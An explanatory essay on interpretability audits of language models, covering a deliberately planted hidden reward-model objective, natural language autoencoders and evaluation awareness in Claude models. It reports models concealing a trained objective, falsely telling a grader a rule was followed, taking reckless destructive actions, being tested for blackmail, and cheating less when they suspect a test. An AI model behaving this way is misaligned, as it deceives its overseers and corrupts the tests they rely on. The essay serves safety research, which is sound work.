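Chatbots often learn from a reward model, a second network that stands in for a human judge and scores their answers during training. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit those mistakes. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues deliberately built a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that did this. They trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as scoring recipes higher for including chocolate, but others were harmful, such as scoring answers lower for advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this behavior.

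The model also began to act on the remaining five, which nobody had rewarded. This is a good reason to think it had the objective of doing whatever it believed a reward model would like, and not just 47 separate habits.

Four teams who knew nothing about the objective or the training then investigated the model. Three had its weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches through the training data.

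It is hard to tell from this how much the internal readings helped, because the same teams that could look inside the network could also search the data, which included documents that more or less stated the answer. The teams also had good reason to expect that there was something to find, unlike an auditor of an ordinary model.

### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that explains a model's activations in ordinary sentences, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of features that the user must then interpret.

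A natural language autoencoder has two parts, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation vector in place of a word and writes a description of it, usually a few short paragraphs long. The reconstructor estimates the original vector from the description alone. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original vector and this estimate. Gradient descent trains the reconstructor to reduce the error, and reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser by giving a higher reward for a smaller error.

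Untrained copies produce nonsense because they have never processed an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first fine-tune both parts on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5. They gave it snippets of text and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Later training changes the content of the descriptions, but their style comes from these summaries, which may also pass on some of Opus 4.5's assumptions.

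The researchers measure success by the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions account for, much as McGrath and colleagues scored their chess probes. The autoencoders scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

This training rewards the verbaliser only for writing text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the vector, whether or not that text is true.

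The two parts could in principle develop a private code, such as using the order of paragraphs to carry information that no human reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the points in the descriptions, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the text.

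False claims that are close to the truth are a more persistent problem. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. If the activation encodes something like "Korean dynastic history", naming a famous example still helps the reconstructor produce roughly the right activation. When the researchers deleted single claims from the descriptions, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim on the right subject hurt more than deleting an irrelevant one. The verbaliser made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training even as the reconstructions improved.

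Because the verbaliser is a complete language model, its descriptions can include guesses. When an activation encodes only the situation a model is in, the verbaliser might infer what a model in that situation would plausibly be thinking and write that down. A linear probe leaves little room for this error because it only computes a weighted sum. A score of 0.8 also leaves a fifth of the variation unexplained, and that fifth could contain what matters to an auditor.

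The researchers trust themes more than details, and give more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens. Both rules come from claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. It is unknown whether they hold equally well for claims about what the model believes or intends, which are the claims an auditor cares about. ARC's reporter raised the same difficulty, since it could be right wherever people could check it but wrong elsewhere. Training does put less pressure on a natural language autoencoder to produce what people expect to hear, because no human or AI judge scores its answers after the initial summaries.

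### AI agents repeat the audit

The planted objective has since become a benchmark for auditing tools, with AI agents in place of the human teams. Bricken and colleagues gave such agents a sparse autoencoder. The agents could succeed only if the autoencoder's training data included the documents about the invented Oxford study. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mostly as an indirect way of searching the documents.

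Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed that possibility by training their tools only on general text. Their agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could prompt the model, inspect its activations and, in some runs, search its training data. A run succeeded only if the final report went beyond listing the model's habits and established that the model had learned they were documented biases of reward models.

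Agents with a natural language autoencoder could reach this conclusion without any training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations at points in the answer, and found one that described the habit as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help under any conditions. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits.

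This is a better result for internal reading than the original exercise, but it warrants caution. The autoencoder started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already encoded the fictional study, and training seems to have drawn that knowledge out. The result also depended on the layer. When the autoencoder was trained on a layer just before the middle of the network, its output mentioned reward models. When it was trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, its output mentioned particular biases but never the idea behind them. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work on the same model had found the relevant feature there, and an auditor with an unfamiliar model would not have that information.

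Access to training data could also make the autoencoder unnecessary. Agents given only the initial training text often searched it for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once, so the autoencoder didn't help them. Agents with all the training data did worse because they assumed the fault lay in the later stages of training and spent most of their time searching there.

### Tracing odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6

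In an ordinary audit, nobody has planted anything in the model for auditors to find, and they usually start from something strange the model has done. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25*, Anthropic began including interpretability audits in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The tools included natural language autoencoders by the time Claude Opus 4.6 was audited.

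Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned that language long before the model began writing in it, and sometimes before the prompt gave any sensible clue. The model seemed to represent the user as a Russian speaker, for example, despite the English prompt. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. They searched the data and found such examples.

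That is about as strong as support for an internal reading gets, because the evidence was outside the network, where anyone with access could look at it. A second case had to be checked with another interpretability method. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and a separate analysis of how features influenced the answer supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the wrongly reported result and not before it, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone.

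Claude Mythos Preview, a later and stronger model, produced a more worrying example in training. It was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one anyway and added a line to the script stating that it had not. Its written reasoning did not explain the line, but the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading the grader.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported something similar about Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task. Internal analysis indicated that the model was aware, while acting, that these actions were transgressive. It would be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model knew it was exceeding its limits or had misunderstood them, and the two faults need different fixes. In each of these cases, though, the analysis was explaining behaviour that someone had already observed.

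### Suspecting a test without saying so

One of Anthropic's safety tests puts a model in a fictional company, where it learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. Anthropic then checks whether the model blackmails him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not, and it never mentioned in its reasoning that the situation might be a test. However, the description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

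Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, undermines test results. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that it also becomes harder to detect as models become more capable, since they are likely to get better at concealing it. Testers can count the cases in which a model says it suspects a test. To look for unstated cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and had a grader flag the response if any description referred to being tested.

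Researchers can't know what Opus 4.6 believed, so they changed conditions that should alter its suspicion and checked whether the measure changed accordingly.

The measure flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 per cent of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never voiced suspicion. Researchers then had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more natural, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical spectrum into a request from somebody in a laboratory. The flagged share fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

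They also steered the model using a direction for being tested. The measure rose when they steered towards it and fell when they steered away. This is the weakest of the checks, because adding a direction for "test" to the activations may make a tool that reads activations mention tests whether or not the model believes it is being tested.

Together, the checks make a good case that the tool detects some unspoken suspicion, but they don't make the percentages meaningful on their own. With 50 descriptions per response, if one in 1,000 descriptions falsely mentioned suspicion and the errors were independent, about 5 per cent of responses would be flagged. The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test, it found less suspicion than the model openly expressed, because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

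A model that suspects it is being tested may or may not behave differently as a result. Anthropic has tried to find out by steering against the model's internal representation of being tested and running the test again. This made Mythos Preview's behaviour slightly worse. In Claude Opus 4.7, it increased deception by more than it had in earlier models.

### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). METR (2026), an independent evaluator, judged the model Anthropic had inspected to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

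For the system card, an investigator with interpretability tools went through the transcripts of an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored each for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the suspicion of a test to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results:

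| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Taken literally, the score means that suspicion of a test influenced something the model did in more than 40% of the transcripts. cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how or how much the model's behaviour changed as a result. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might only skip a step that seems pointless in a simulation, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

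The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This is compatible with Anthropic's 43 per cent because AISI used different tests and counted cases where the model considered the possibility, while Anthropic's score also requires the suspicion to have shaped a choice. *Overview*, a wiki about the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts, but this measure is different too, so the figures don't establish a trend.

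Some evidence on the missing question comes from outside the company. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment that tempts it to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, tests could badly understate how often a model cheats. Suppose a model recognised 96 per cent of its tests, cheated in 7 per cent of those, and cheated 34 per cent of the time otherwise. Testers would measure a rate of about 8 per cent, less than a quarter of the rate in real use.

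The comparison between Claude models also depends on the natural language autoencoders used to read them. Each autoencoder starts as a copy of the model it reads, so a new model generally needs a new autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained separate ones for Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If Anthropic did the same for the models in the table, part of the rise could come from a more sensitive autoencoder.

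Within the development of a single model, Anthropic usually builds the autoencoder from an early snapshot and applies it to later versions, which resembles reusing an old probe. The researchers say this seems to work well but they did not study it carefully. Training can make activation monitors less reliable, so the practice is worth studying more closely. Model diffing would be one way to look for changes that an old autoencoder misses.

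### Amodei's hope and Nanda's doubt

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case for this work in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wanted something like a brain scan for AI that would very likely find a model's tendencies to deceive or seek power, and that developers could repeat after each attempt to fix them. He cited the exercise with the planted objective as an early sign that this was possible, and set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He saw a race between interpretability and AI capabilities, because very powerful systems might arrive at about the same time, and he thought it unacceptable for humanity to know nothing about how they work.

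Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, in effect replied about ten days later with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda accepts that the tools are useful but objects to relying on them for a guarantee. Present methods leave part of a network's activity unexplained, researchers have no good way to tell how much they have missed, and failing to find deception is very different from showing that there is none. He thinks behavioural tests have equally serious limits against a system cleverer than its testers, so he recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several. A commenter who agreed with him worried about the opposite outcome, in which interpretability works very well but the rest of alignment remains unsolved, and people build a dangerous system anyway.

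Nanda's and Amodei's later statements are closer to each other. In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would work instead on problems where it could measure progress. It cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 as an example to follow. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei presented interpretability as one of several defences. He still thought it had a unique advantage, because understanding how a model works might let people deduce what it would do in situations they can't test.

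The Claude audits have not yet come close to that kind of deduction. They do support Amodei's more modest claim that the tools can help find what is wrong with a real model. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues were still unsure whether current methods of looking inside models are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

### Ruling out a bad goal

To certify that a model has no bad goal, an auditor would have to rely on having found none. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the audit would find such a goal if it existed. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal before an audit that never raises false alarms. If the audit detects such goals 75 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.025/0.925, or about 2.7 per cent. If it detects them only 25 per cent of the time, a clean result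 lowers the chance to about 7.7 per cent.

Three of the four human teams succeeded, but this doesn't establish a detection rate for new models, because all four examined the same model, whose objective came from documents written to instil it. A goal that arose by accident might have no such documents behind it and no convenient phrase, such as "reward model bias", for a verbaliser to produce. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information may be impossible to put into words, and give the example of a model with a backdoor that can't describe its own trigger. Each activation also takes about 500 tokens to describe, so reading the activation at every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, and real audits often involve much longer transcripts.

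Anthropic doesn't claim to have certified its models in this sense. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls it "very unlikely" that the models it covers have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The report draws on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the details of how these models were trained, and the alignment assessment. It judges that each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. Combining them works best if they fail for different reasons. But if a model behaves well when it suspects a test, that could weaken at least two of them, since both the assessment and the experience with earlier models rely partly on tests. The report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common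 than Anthropic believes, and that a model's capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with that rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed commentary on the system card.
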